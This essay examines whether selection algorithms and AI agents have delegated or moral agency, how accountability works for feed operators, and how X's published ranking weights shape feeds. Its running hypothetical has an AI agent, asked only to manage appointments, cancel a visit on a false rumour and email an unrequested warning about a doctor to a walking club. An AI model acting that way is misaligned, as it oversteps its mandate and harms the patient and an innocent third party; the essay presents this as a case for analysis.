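# Delegated agency and accountability in algorithmic selection

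## What does it mean to say that an algorithm has delegated agency?

Search engines, social media feeds, recommender systems and AI assistants sort through more material than anyone could read and show each user a small part of it. Communication scholars call this algorithmic selection. Editors at newspapers and broadcasters have long done similar sorting, and scholars have argued about what changed when software took over some of the work. *Governance by Algorithms* (Just and Latzer, 2016) describes selection algorithms as "relatively autonomous actors with delegated (moral) agency" and argues that the systems around them produce outcomes that are less controllable and less predictable than those of the mass media.

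When a person opens a social media app at breakfast, the app shows ten posts out of several thousand recent ones from friends and strangers. The evening before, a newspaper editor chose six stories for the front page from a couple of hundred. The editor made one page for all readers, with only a general picture of who they were, and relied on news factors, the trade's criteria for what makes an event newsworthy. If a reader complains, the editor can explain why the flood led and the football did not. The app selects its ten posts for one person in an instant, based on what that person and others have clicked on, who knows whom, and where the phone is. Nobody at the company sees the ten posts before they appear or could have listed them the day before.

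The newspaper is an editorial system, in which identifiable people choose what to publish and a named editor or publisher answers for it. The feed's operator is the company that runs it.

### From input to output

Just and Latzer define algorithmic selection as the automated assignment of relevance to pieces of information. In a fuller definition, they add that the assignment works by a statistical assessment of "decentrally generated data signals", such as clicks, links and purchases. These signals are decentrally generated because many people, rather than the operator, produce them for their own reasons.

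The definition is based on a three-stage model from *The economics of algorithmic selection on the Internet* (Latzer, Hollnbuchner and colleagues, 2016). The first stage, input, consists of a user's request, any information the system holds about that user, and a basic data set to select from. In the breakfast case, opening the app is the request and the thousands of eligible posts are the data set.

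The algorithms themselves operate in the throughput stage. They use statistical operations to select elements from the data set and assign each a degree of relevance. Saurwein, Just and Latzer (2017), in *Algorithmische Selektion im Internet*, mention the number of links to a page and the user's profile as typical data, and matching, sorting and filtering as typical operations. For example, a feed might estimate how likely a user is to tap on each eligible post, keep the top few dozen and put them in order.

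The output may be a ranking, a recommendation, a bid for an advertising slot, a text or a piece of music. Often the output then serves as input, so what a user does with the ten posts shown at breakfast helps determine the ten shown at lunch.

The operator's employees decide which data the algorithm uses, what must never appear and what objective the ranking has, meaning the quantity it should increase. They do not decide about individual posts. A newspaper front page goes through similar stages, from incoming news agency reports to the printed page, but a person who can give reasons decides how relevant each story is.

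### Imposed and delegated agency

Just and Latzer draw on the philosopher of technology Carl Mitcham to answer whether the algorithm in the middle stage is merely a tool or itself acts. In *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, Mitcham (2014) reviewed several decades of argument over whether artefacts can be agents. Two of the positions he reviewed are relevant here.

On one view, artefacts have only a secondary or imposed agency, meaning that they extend what some human wants. The standard example is Langdon Winner's contested story that the New York planner Robert Moses built overpasses on Long Island too low for buses, which kept poor Black residents out of certain suburbs. The overpasses affect people, but the intention is Moses's alone, and the overpasses have no options to choose between.

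The idea of delegated agency comes from the sociologist Bruno Latour. In his example, a town that installs a speed bump transfers the job of enforcing the speed limit from a police officer to the concrete. Latour sees no deep difference between the two, because the officer also acts by delegation, from the law or from a superior. Mitcham doubts whether delegated agency in this sense is agency at all. He thinks there is some common-sense truth in the view that artefacts are not agents because they have no inner life that they could themselves change. He makes a partial exception for the most advanced artificial intelligence, which one can reasonably describe as having options and selecting among them.

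Just and Latzer keep the terms "delegated agency" and "imposed agency" but distinguish them differently. For Latour, a speed bump counts as a delegate even though it can do only one thing. For Just and Latzer, delegated agency requires a range of possible actions, within which the algorithm acts for someone else, much as a member of parliament acts for voters. Without such a range, agency is imposed, as with a printing press or a simple selection from a small data set, such as a list of a club's notices in date order. This distinction is better than the one they started from because an observer can check whether the technology could have produced different results within the limits that its principal (the person or body on whose behalf it acts) had set.

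They then place most current and expected algorithmic selection in the delegated class, for three technical reasons. Machine learning lets programs find unexpected similarities between old and new data, and so handle non-routine tasks. Large data sets give programs more to learn from. Software engineering itself has also become more automated and more divided among many people.

Four years later, in *Governance by and of Algorithms on the Internet*, Latzer and Just (2020) were more careful. They write that only some of the systems behind internet services count as machine learning or any other kind of artificial intelligence, and that many services, including search engines and recommenders, augment human decisions more than they replace them. If learning is what gives an algorithm its range of choice, "the majority" was probably too much to claim in 2016, although the claim has become easier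 to defend as the share of learning systems has grown. The point about augmenting weakens the argument less, because a secretary who draws up a shortlist has a good deal of discretion even if someone else makes the appointment.

An "autonomous" algorithm still depends on people. According to *Algorithmic governance*, a survey of research on social ordering by software, scholars in the field reject the idea that algorithms are outside forces that rule the world on their own. Just and Latzer do not hold that view either. They describe agency as distributed between humans and algorithms, and also among algorithms, and they call the algorithm's scope of action "pre-defined – but barely controllable". There is some tension in that phrase, because whoever defines the scope controls at least its boundary. How much they control what happens inside it remains open.

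### Why control and predictability should fall

Part of Just and Latzer's argument is that once programs learn their rules from data, no one can assume their output will stay predictable. They also argue that even software engineers increasingly do not know what their own selection algorithms produce, citing a magazine article in *Slate*.

Just and Latzer treat the internet as a complex adaptive system, whose many interdependent parts adjust by trial and error without central steering. Developers design software, and self-learning software shapes other software. Users and the programs they use change each other. Societies put pressure on developers and users through laws and markets. In such a system, effects are out of proportion to their causes, results alter the conditions that produced them, and large-scale patterns appear that no participant planned. They infer that anyone who tries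 to govern through algorithms, whether a company or a state, will face more and more unintended consequences.

This argument does not depend on algorithms having agency. Traffic jams can form without any driver intending them, and people do not conclude that roads have discretion. The argument also does not establish that a feed is less predictable than a newspaper. Newspapers too have readers, advertisers, sources and rivals who react to one another, so one would have to show that a feed's surroundings are more complex in ways that affect the outcome. Personalisation and speed make this plausible, but the 2016 article does not establish it.

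Just and Latzer drew on a survey of more than 80 internet services, which the research group had screened with a basic analytical grid and sorted into nine functions: search, aggregation, surveillance, forecasting, filtering, recommendation, scoring, content production and allocation (of advertisements, for instance). They also examined the ten most visited websites of July 2015 and found algorithmic selection on every one, either as the product itself or in support of it. This is good evidence that algorithmic selection was widespread, but it does not show that algorithms are less predictable than newsrooms. To show that, the researchers would have needed to compare an operator's forecasts with what its system went on to do, then run the same test on a newsroom, and they did neither.

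Saurwein and colleagues concede that writers on the risks of algorithmic selection often illustrate them with hypothetical cases and cannot always back their fears with data. They list nine risks, including a loss of human self-determination, which they connect with the uncontrollability of algorithms. They found no countermeasure to this risk that anyone had taken or even proposed. In 2020 Latzer and Just, of the same group, still described empirical research on the risks people actually experience as scarce. The claim about control and predictability is therefore best read as a hypothesis that follows from a theory of complex systems.

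### Four claims in one sentence

Just and Latzer sum up their argument in one concluding sentence, which makes at least four claims: that algorithms have delegated agency, that this agency is in some sense moral, that the outcomes are harder to control and predict than those of the mass media, and that accountability suffers. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false.

A route planner chooses roads on a driver's behalf and within limits the driver sets, such as no tolls or motorways. It has delegated agency by the definition above, but few people would call it good or wicked. Philosophers disagree about whether moral agency requires more than a range of choice, and some of the disagreement comes from the word "delegate". Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman, writing in the same volume as Mitcham, warn that comparisons with people who act for others often blur the difference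 between handing over a task and handing over responsibility. Moses's bridges have no delegated agency, because they choose nothing. But if the story about them is true, they wronged bus passengers, and someone who uses "moral" loosely can apply the word to them.

A system can also be unpredictable without having discretion. A feed that ranks posts by how often people have shared them follows a fixed rule that anyone can understand, yet its operator cannot say which post will be at the top tomorrow, because that depends on what millions of people do in the meantime. Conversely, a system with wide discretion may be easy to steer in the respect that its operator cares about. In 2014 Nieman Lab described the outrage over an experiment in which Facebook altered the type of posts that 600,000 users saw, to study the spread of emotion. Facebook could shift the mix of posts without an employee choosing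 each one.

Controllability and predictability are different. Controllability is how reliably an operator can get the outcome it intends by changing the system, and predictability is how accurately anyone can forecast the outcome from what they know beforehand. For example, a newspaper editor controls tomorrow's front page until the presses run, but the page is hard to predict because most of the news has not happened yet.

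An operator with perfect control and perfect foresight could still keep its ranking secret and be accountable to nobody. People also regularly answer for things they did not foresee. A minister, for example, has to explain a department's failures to parliament, including those the minister learned about from the newspapers. Whether accountability suffers when prediction fails therefore depends on what accountability consists of.

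### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Suppose one of the ten posts at breakfast falsely states that a named local doctor has lost her licence. The feed shows the post to half the town, and patients leave her.

Responsibility is a moral relation that concerns whom the doctor can fairly blame or ask for reasons. That surely includes the author of the post, and perhaps a manager at the company who had read warnings that the ranking favoured such rumours and left it running. Liability is a legal duty, and the question is whether a court will make the author or the company pay her damages or take the post down. Accountability concerns whether the company has to explain itself to somebody. The manager may deserve blame even if no law covers the case, and a court may order the company to pay even if no single employee did anything blameworthy. If a regulator questions the company and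 finds that it behaved acceptably, the company has been fully accountable without being blameworthy or liable.

The most useful definition of accountability comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, which describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. The consequences range from fines to a ruined reputation. They need only be possible, but without that possibility, Bovens argues, the actor is only giving out information. He refers to consequences rather than sanctions because an ombudsman often cannot impose sanctions but still obtains redress for people.

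This definition excludes several things that are sometimes treated as accountability. It excludes transparency, because an organisation can publish everything without any particular forum examining it. This matters for algorithms because one popular remedy is to make companies disclose their source code, and Just and Latzer doubt that disclosure would bring much democratic control. The definition also excludes orders and financial incentives, which direct conduct without requiring anyone to justify it. Finally, it excludes consulting the public in advance, because accountability in Bovens's sense concerns what an actor has already done.

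Under this definition, the actor in the doctor's case is the operator, not the feed's ranking algorithm. However much agency the algorithm has, it cannot feel obliged to explain itself, cannot justify its conduct and has nothing to lose. The doctor can call the operator to account without having delegated anything to it because, as Bovens points out, many forums, such as courts, are not principals of the actors before them. A forum also does not need to find out first which of several thousand employees made the decisive mistake, because it can hold the organisation to account as a single actor for the collective result.

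Delegation may still make a result harder to explain. The editor can say why a story led the front page. The company can say what objective it gave the ranking, which data it used, what it tested and which warnings it received, but it may be unable to say why this rumour overtook everything else that morning. Some forums will accept an account of how the company built and supervised the system, while others will want the reason for the particular result. Accountability also requires a forum. Bovens wrote about public bodies, which parliaments and audit offices oversee, whereas the operators that Just and Latzer found dominating algorithmic selection are private companies with users all over the world. Such a company may choose to hold press briefings and publish reports, but unless a court or a regulator has jurisdiction over it, hardly anyone can oblige it to answer the doctor's questions.

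## Can an algorithm be a moral agent?

Moral agency, the capacity to do right or wrong, must involve more than the range of choice a route planner has, but philosophers disagree about what else it involves. Some think that affecting what people do is enough. Others think a system must be able to change its own rules, or have intentions, or be conscious.

The feed that showed half a town a false rumour about a local doctor meets some of these conditions. An AI agent, a system built on a language model that uses tools such as a browser or email to pursue a goal over many steps, meets more of them. Suppose one of the doctor's patients tells such an agent to keep the month's medical appointments in order. The agent comes across the rumour, cancels the patient's next visit and, without being asked, emails a warning to the patient's walking club.

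Calling an algorithm an "agent" doesn't settle whether it is a moral agent. Singapore's January 2026 framework describes AI agents as having "some degree of independent planning and action taking" towards a user-defined goal. Raji and Bashir (2026) quote this definition in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, a review of 21 peer-reviewed papers. They found that some authors classify AI agents by their ability to pursue goals on their own, and others by their relation to a principal. Raji and Bashir associate the relation to a principal with moral agency, but that relation is not enough to make something a moral agent. A carrier pigeon also acts on its owner's behalf, and nobody considers it morally at fault for getting lost.

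### Making a difference

Latour's standard is the easiest to meet, because he calls anything that makes a difference to a course of events an actant. People delegate tasks to things, and the things then prescribe behaviour to people. His speed bump, for example, slows even drivers who don't care about the speed limit. In the same way, a company delegates the sorting of posts to a ranking algorithm, and people who want readers learn to write what the ranking favours. By this definition the feed and the AI agent are both actants, but so are the patient's phone and the rumour. Just and Latzer summarise the theory as treating humans and algorithms as equal actants within the network.

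That equality removes a distinction that ethics needs. Unlike the phone, the author of the rumour could have asked whether it was true. Latour's defenders can answer that he offers a method for describing events, and that an investigator who assumes only people matter will overlook what the ranking contributed. This is a good reason to trace the ranking's effects, but it does not make the ranking a wrongdoer.

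The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek gives things a more specific moral role, that of mediating people's choices. In his best-known example, an ultrasound scan shows expectant parents that their child may have a disability, and they must then make a decision that earlier generations never faced. Similarly, the doctor's patients decide for themselves whether to leave her, but only after seeing the rumour at the top of the feed. The AI agent fits this account less well, because when it cancels the appointment, the patient has not made a choice for it to mediate.

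Brey (2014) objects to attributing moral agency to artefacts at all. He prefers to call them moral factors, meaning components of a network that have moral implications. A researcher can then study what a particular artefact contributes, in one arrangement or across many, without treating it as an agent. A follower of Verbeek might reply that "factor" suggests an influence on a choice that would have existed anyway, when the scanner creates the choice. That is true of the scanner, but it shows only how much an artefact can matter. People can still criticise and redesign the feed using Brey's vocabulary, so they lose little by adopting it.

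The sociologist Werner Rammert distinguishes grades of agency, which leaves room between Latour's equality and Brey's exclusion. At the lowest grade something merely brings about a change, at a higher one it could also have acted otherwise, and at the highest it acts on intentions and reasons. The speed bump belongs at the bottom and the feed in the middle. The AI agent belongs at the top, at least outwardly, because it can produce a plan and state reasons for it. Rammert also holds that people, machines and programs share agency, much as pilots, an autopilot and air traffic controllers fly a passenger jet together. Just and Latzer took their idea of distributed agency from him, along with three marks of algorithmic agents: they react, take initiative and interact with others.

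Such a scale does not show where moral agency begins. A chess program has a huge range of possible moves, but nobody holds it morally responsible for the ones it makes. Rammert's aim, however, was to describe how people and machines get things done together, and his grades distinguish a speed bump from an AI agent, which Latour's single category does not.

### Changing one's own rules

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, proposed a threshold for agency that deliberately does not require a mind. They begin with the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer chooses to look at. At a chosen level, a system is an agent if it is interactive, meaning it responds to a stimulus by changing its state; autonomous, meaning it can also change its state without a stimulus; and adaptable, meaning its experience can change the rules that govern its changes of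 state.

In *The Ethics of Information*, Floridi (2013) requires an agent to be interactive, autonomous and adaptable, because if anything that affects its surroundings were an agent, earthquakes would count. He then imagines watching various things through a video camera for 30 seconds. Observed this way, a rock meets none of the criteria. A pendulum is autonomous but does not interact, a postbox interacts but is neither autonomous nor adaptable, and a person meets all three criteria.

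The level of abstraction matters most for learning, and Floridi illustrates this with Menace, a matchbox machine that Donald Michie described in 1961. Menace plays noughts and crosses. It has 304 boxes, one for each position in which it may have to move. Each box contains coloured beads that stand for possible moves, and a bead drawn at random determines the move. After a defeat, one bead for each move played comes out of its box, and after a draw or a win more beads of the same colour go in. After enough games Menace never loses.

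Someone who watches a single game sees Menace interact and act autonomously but cannot see it learn. Its play improves over a whole tournament, so at that level it is adaptable and counts as an agent. But someone who looks inside the boxes and reads the instructions finds only a fixed rule for adding and removing beads. At that level Menace is not adaptable and therefore not an agent.

The feed behaves like Menace. A reader who uses it for a month sees its selection change with experience, whereas an engineer who can read the training code sees a fixed procedure that updates numbers. The AI agent is a harder case. While the agent works, its language model typically stays the same, but the text the model works from changes, including earlier messages and the agent's own notes. The patient may see an assistant that learns preferences, while the engineer sees an unchanged model with a longer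 text to process. Floridi allows for systems that store their rules as part of their state, and says that adaptability may then follow from the other two criteria.

Floridi holds that an agent need only be capable of causing moral good or evil to count as a moral agent. He imagines two agents, H and W, one human and the other software, that monitor a hospital patient, adjust the treatment and revise their own procedures. H kills the patient and W cures her. Floridi argues that an observer who cannot tell which one is human has to accept both as moral agents.

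The thought experiment proves less than Floridi wants. If two things look the same at a chosen level, that level may leave out the difference between them, as two sealed envelopes look alike whatever is in them. Floridi answers that nobody has guaranteed access to intentions, even other people's, so an analysis should keep to what observers can see. But people constantly infer one another's intentions from what they do and how they explain it, and they are often right, so intentions are less hidden than his answer requires.

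*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) instead criticizes the choice of level of abstraction. It contrasts the user's view with the designer's and argues that, at the designer's level, an agent controlled by a table it cannot modify is not a moral agent, and its designer is fully responsible for what it does. Floridi's reply to arguments of this type is that if a lower-level explanation were enough to abolish moral agency, neuroscience might one day abolish it in humans too. This is a good reply to the claim that a mechanism rules out agency, but it does not help much in choosing a level. Floridi himself says that people choose levels for a purpose and have to justify that purpose. If the purpose is to decide whom to blame, it would be odd to choose a level that leaves out the designer.

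Floridi and Sanders also propose a test for whether a moral agent is good or evil. A threshold function turns the agent's observable features into a number, and the agent is good as long as that number stays within a tolerance agreed beforehand. For an email filter, the number could be the percentage of messages it misfiles. For the feed, it could be the share of false health claims among the posts it shows, with a tolerance of one in a thousand. But a feed that stayed within this limit would count as good even in the month it ruined the doctor. People also have to choose the tolerance, so the test measures how well a system meets a human standard. A regulator might well find that measurement useful, but it is little evidence of the system's own morality.

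Floridi recognises that the strongest objection is that nobody can sensibly praise or blame software. He answers it by separating accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for a good or bad outcome if it is the source of that outcome, and responsible only if it also had the right intentional states. Oedipus was accountable for his father's death because he was the source of it, but he was not responsible because he did not mean to kill his father. Floridi also counts search-and-rescue dogs, which save lives, as moral agents, although the search is a game to them.

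This notion of accountability requires much less than Bovens's, which involves explaining oneself to a forum, something no one asks of a dog. The term "moral agent" may also add nothing to "adaptable cause of good or harm". Floridi replies that parents correct small children long before they hold them responsible, so moral evaluation involves more than blame. But parents do this partly to make the children responsible later. Dogs will not become responsible, so "training" seems an adequate word for correcting them, and for correcting the feed.

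### Intending to act

In *Computer systems* (2006), the philosopher Deborah Johnson agrees with Floridi that computers matter morally, but holds that they are moral entities, not moral agents. She takes five conditions for agency from the philosophy of action. An agent must have beliefs, desires and, above all, an intention to act. It must also behave outwardly, its internal state must cause that behaviour, the behaviour must have an effect, and the effect must be on someone who can be helped or harmed by it. The feed easily meets the last four conditions. Its calculations put the rumour on thousands of screens, and the doctor loses her patients.

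According to Johnson, an algorithm fails the condition that a moral agent must have an intending to act. She describes two men, John and Jack, with identical beliefs and desires about a woman named Mary, who they think is about to do something terrible. Each has a gun within reach, but only John shoots. Johnson says only John has the intending to act, which she traces to his freedom. Floridi has a less demanding notion of freedom, in which a system is free if it could have acted differently had it chosen differently. Johnson replies that even if some computers are non-deterministic, nobody can know whether they are non-deterministic in the same way as humans.

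Johnson's argument has a gap. She concedes that human freedom is somewhat mysterious. Since nobody can compare it with a computer's workings, she concludes that computers can never be moral agents on their own. But this ignorance only supports suspending judgement. AI agents make the gap more noticeable. Before it cancels the appointment, the patient's agent may write out the goal, a claim about the doctor's licence and a decision to cancel, then carry out that decision. Johnson would say that words like "belief" apply to such states only metaphorically. She may be right, but then she has to explain what is missing, and appealing to a freedom that no one can detect does little to explain it.

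The rest of Johnson's case does not depend on freedom. She argues that a computer system always acts together with the people who designed it and the people who use it. She compares it to a landmine that kills a child years after the battle. The mine explodes without anyone's help, but its designers made it to explode under pressure and soldiers put it in that field. She thinks the same is true of systems that learn. She discusses a program that breaks into computers and gradually discovers the most efficient way to do so, until neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. The program still learns the way someone programmed it to learn, and if the designer and user don't know how it works, that means only that they have taken a risk.

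One objection to Johnson is that parents also shape their children without acting through them for ever. She could reply that parents do not build children for a task and deploy them, which is a real difference. A greater difficulty is that her three-part scheme of designer, artefact and user fits a landmine better than a feed. The feed's "user" could be the company that runs it, the patient who reads it or the thousands of people whose clicks pushed the rumour upwards, and their intentions have little in common.

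Johnson and Thomas Powers (2009) give a more positive description in *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, comparing computers to lawyers, stockbrokers and performers' managers, who pursue a client's interests within the limits of a role. A stockbroker may want nothing from a transaction except to do the job properly. Computers can play such a role without being conscious or persons, and Johnson and Powers suggest that people should set standards of diligence for them, perhaps before putting them into operation. They even refer to the moral agency of computers, which is hard to reconcile with the title of Johnson's earlier paper unless they mean the agency of a role.

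The comparison suits the AI agent, which has one client and a task. A competent human secretary would have checked the medical register before cancelling, and would not have written to the walking club. The comparison suits the feed less well because the feed selects posts for a reader while also serving its operator and the operator's advertisers, which would be a conflict of interest for a lawyer. The main objection is that human surrogates are already moral agents. A lawyer can refuse a disgraceful instruction, and without a person who can refuse, the role is only a set of tasks. Johnson and Powers can reply that we can check a surrogate's diligence without settling what goes on inside it. Their model is therefore the most useful of these for setting standards, but it shows only that a computer can fall short of a standard, not that it can do wrong.

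### Knowing right from wrong

Kenneth Himma thinks algorithms lack the consciousness that moral agency requires. In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, he starts from two conditions that he regards as widely accepted. A moral agent must choose its acts freely, and it must know right from wrong. He argues that both conditions presuppose consciousness. He adds that praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel things like pride and shame. In his view, dogs are agents because they perform acts, but they cannot deliberate on reasons, so Floridi's rescue dog would not be a moral agent.

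Himma divides the knowledge of right and wrong into four abilities. An agent must understand concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", and grasp basic principles such as the one against harming people intentionally. It must also recognise which facts make a principle relevant, such as a loaded gun being pointed at someone's head, and apply the principle correctly to clear cases, such as setting fire to a person. The feed has none of these abilities. It ranks posts by estimating which ones a user will tap on, and that calculation does not include whether a post wrongs anybody.

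Language models change this part of the argument. A current model asked whether one may set fire to a person, or which facts about the rumour make it wrong to pass on, will usually answer as a thoughtful adult would. Judging by its performance, it has all four abilities. It may fail to use them, as the patient's agent did when it sent the email, but people sometimes fail to use them too. Someone who denies that the model knows right from wrong now has to argue that correct answers are not enough.

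Véliz (2021) argues that algorithms cannot be moral agents because they feel nothing. She compares them to philosophical zombies, imaginary creatures that are physically identical to humans but have no experiences. She argues that nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without having felt pain. She also argues that an algorithm's values could at most be items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their importance, and that a being that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons. On this view, the AI agent could write a perfect paragraph about the doctor's distress without understanding that distress.

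Semler (2025) argues that moral agency does not require consciousness, and judges candidates by their capacities. Semler points out that some sceptics think having intentions requires experience, while others, like Himma, think deliberation and understanding do. One can therefore ask whether each capacity requires experience. Language models are good evidence that recognising a relevant fact or applying a rule does not. Véliz's point about pain is harder to dismiss. Yet people are held responsible for causing harms they have never felt themselves, and a surgeon who has never had an operation can still wrong a patient by operating carelessly. Véliz could reply that the surgeon has felt pain of some kind.

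Himma's remark about pride and shame does not depend on this dispute, and language models do not weaken it. Even if a system could do wrong without being conscious, blaming it might be pointless. In that case, it could be a moral agent without being a fit target for blame, much as Floridi proposed, though for a different reason.

### The company as a precedent

People already blame companies, which have no feelings of their own. List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that some organised groups can be responsible for what they do, over and above the responsibility of their members. To be responsible, in the theory that List developed with Philip Pettit, a group must face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge its options by moral standards, and control which one it takes. Volkswagen, for instance, knew what emissions limits were for and could have complied with them.

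List (2021) extends the comparison to AI systems, which, like companies, are non-human agents that pursue goals and affect society. He tentatively concludes that some AI systems, like companies, might qualify as responsible moral agents, even without being conscious. He would consider giving them a stronger moral status if they became conscious, but regards that as very hypothetical.

By these conditions, the company that runs the feed is a moral agent, but the feed's ranking algorithm is not, because it cannot judge its options morally. The AI agent comes closer than the algorithm because it faced a choice that mattered and can produce moral judgements about its options. Its control is harder to assess, because the developer shaped its dispositions and the patient decided which accounts it could use.

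The comparison depends on companies being agents in their own right, and Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, asks whether groups really exist. She contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work on how individuals coordinate their intentions. If a company is only people who have synchronised their intentions, its responsibility may simply be theirs, and it offers no precedent for a machine. Even if groups are agents, a company has members who can feel ashamed and change what it does, and a language model does not. List's supporters can respond that his conditions do not depend on the comparison, since one can ask directly whether an AI system can judge its options and control what it does. This seems right, but the argument then loses much of its appeal, which it had because people already accept blaming companies.

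Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, disputes List's policy conclusion. List would have regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if engineers have made it function as a moral agent or someone has agreed to take over the liability. Da Silva thinks requiring moral AI is too onerous, given the technical challenges and the other ways of checking a system's quality. He also argues that liability agreements work only because they apply existing norms for group responsibility that have their own justification. If so, AI needs no norms of its own.

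### Whom the doctor can blame

None of these positions absolves the people involved. Floridi, who goes furthest in counting software as a moral agent, says explicitly that its creators remain responsible for what they design and how they design it. The dispute is over whether the machine is also a moral agent.

In the case of the feed, Latour gives the doctor a long list of contributors and no way of ranking them by guilt. Rammert's grades narrow the list to those who could have acted otherwise and can give reasons. On Verbeek's account, the designers share responsibility because they arranged how patients would come across the rumour, though the patients are still responsible for believing it. Himma would hold responsible whoever wrote the post and any manager who knowingly let the ranking favour such rumours. Johnson would hold responsible the designers and users who took a risk with the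 ranking, and List would also include the company itself.

Floridi would treat the ranking algorithm as a source of evil without blaming it. He lists measures that resemble human penalties: monitoring and modification, isolation from the rest of the network, and deletion without a backup. Antivirus programs already do much the same to infected files. These measures are meant to prevent further harm, not to assign blame for past harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* uses "responsibility" for both prevention and blame, which may explain why a proposal to repair a machine can sound like a proposal to punish it.

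The positions differ more over the AI agent's email. Johnson would blame the developer who built the agent and perhaps the patient who gave it access to the account, even though neither foresaw the message. Under the surrogate model, the agent fell below the standard of a competent secretary, but Johnson and Powers leave open whether the agent, its designers or both should answer for that. Himma would not blame the agent even if it sent the doctor an apology, because it would feel no shame. List could in principle blame the agent if it can judge its options and control what it does. If it cannot, his policy would still have required someone to accept liability before anyone used such an agent where the stakes were high.

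## What is handed over when a choice is delegated to an algorithm?

People hand choices over to algorithms, whether or not algorithms can do wrong. Economists and political scientists study delegation as a principal-agent relation, in which a principal gives an agent a mandate to do something. For example, a homeowner asks an estate agent to sell a house at a good price. The mandate leaves the agent some discretion, because the owner cannot foresee every offer. The agent also learns things the owner does not know, such as how keen a buyer is, so the owner cannot easily tell whether a disappointing price reflects a weak market or a lazy agent.

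Agency loss is the value to the principal of the ideal choice minus the value of the choice the agent makes. If the best buyer would have paid £300,000 and the agent settles for £285,000, the agency loss is £15,000. Delegating may still have been sensible, since an owner selling alone might have got only £270,000. Likewise, a feed can fall well short of the ideal selection and still be better than what the reader would have found unaided, because no reader has time to look through several thousand posts each morning.

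Human agents often cause agency loss because they have interests of their own. An estate agent, for example, earns little extra commission on the last £15,000 of a sale price and may prefer a quick sale. Principals respond with bonuses and monitoring, which bring the agent's interests closer to theirs. A ranking algorithm has no such interests, so a bonus would not change its choices. When those choices disappoint, either its forecasts were wrong or the people who wrote its mandate specified something other than what they wanted.

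The feed's principal is less obvious. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical work on personal AI assistants, ties delegated agency to a mandate that the principal can revoke. Ferreira separates holding this mandate from owning the system. A customer may hold the mandate over an assistant that a vendor runs, in which case the customer can withdraw the assistant's authority and the vendor can switch it off. The patient who asked an AI agent to keep the month's appointments in order is clearly its principal. With the feed, the operator writes the mandate and can rewrite it at any time. A reader can close the app or unfollow people, but cannot change what the ranking counts. By Ferreira's test, the principal is the operator and not the reader, even if the operator hopes to please the reader.

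### A mandate written in numbers

The patient could give the AI agent its mandate in a sentence. A feed's operator needs one that a computer can apply to thousands of posts in an instant, and usually writes it as a formula:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each user action)

For each post, the system estimates the probability that a particular reader will like it, reply to it, share it and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top.

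| | Probability of a like | Probability of a reply | Score with both weights at 1 | Score with replies weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

With both weights at 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.08, so A ranks higher. If the operator raises the weight of a reply to 5, A scores 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.15 and B scores 0.04 + 5 × 0.04 = 0.24, so B ranks higher. The order changes when the reply weight passes 2, even if the posts and the reader stay the same.

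People chose which actions count and how much each is worth. The machine learned the four probabilities from records of how users had reacted to earlier posts. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe estimating the probabilities as a forecasting task and setting the weights as a judgement by the platform. Data alone cannot show that a reply is worth five likes. An operator could test which weights keep the most readers coming back, but choosing that goal is also a value judgement.

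The operator still hands over a good deal when it leaves the forecasts to the algorithm. Nobody at the company knows that this reader has a 4 per cent chance of replying to post B, and nobody could check the estimate by looking at the post. Users also have some influence on the estimate. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) that two different algorithms trained on the same data generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets. The past behaviour of readers therefore determines much of what the operator's mandate leaves open.

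### What X still settles by hand

In March 2023 Twitter, now X, became the first major social media platform to publish such a formula when it released much of the code behind its For You feed. As Li and Gao describe the system, it gathered about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half from accounts the user followed. A simple statistical model narrowed these down, and a neural network predicted the user's reactions from several thousand pieces of information about the post, its author and the user. In the formula, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5.

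According to Narayanan, Twitter stored the weights separately from the code because staff adjusted them often, and it had to publish them separately too. The code did show that the company had also decided to multiply the scores of paying subscribers' posts by a factor of two to four.

In 2025 X updated the published code and added its language model, Grok, to the moderation, annotation and ranking of posts. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced decisions in that version backwards from the finished feed through about 615,000 lines of code. At 13 points they could trace no further because the release did not contain the model, service, list of labels or setting involved. For example, they could see that the system multiplied the scores of posts from accounts a user did not follow by a default factor of 0.75, but not whether X used that value in practice. The parts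 that filtered and ranked posts were among the hardest to inspect.

X then rebuilt the system and published a new version on 20 January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported. In notes accompanying the code that May, X (2026) said it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". Engineers no longer chose which facts about posts and users might be relevant. Instead, a model based on Grok used what the user had liked, answered and shared to predict 15 actions, from replying to blocking the author. The weighted sum remained, as did filters that removed old posts, repeats and posts containing muted words.

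That August, X published the weights it was using. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press report, lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying a post's link to pass it on. The negative weights are much larger in magnitude, at −43.2 for marking a post "not interested" and −234 for reporting it. Post B would have beaten post A by 0.56 to 0.185 with the 2023 weights, and it wins by 0.22 to 0.10 with those of August 2026. Its lead is proportionally smaller because a reply is now worth 10 likes instead of 27.

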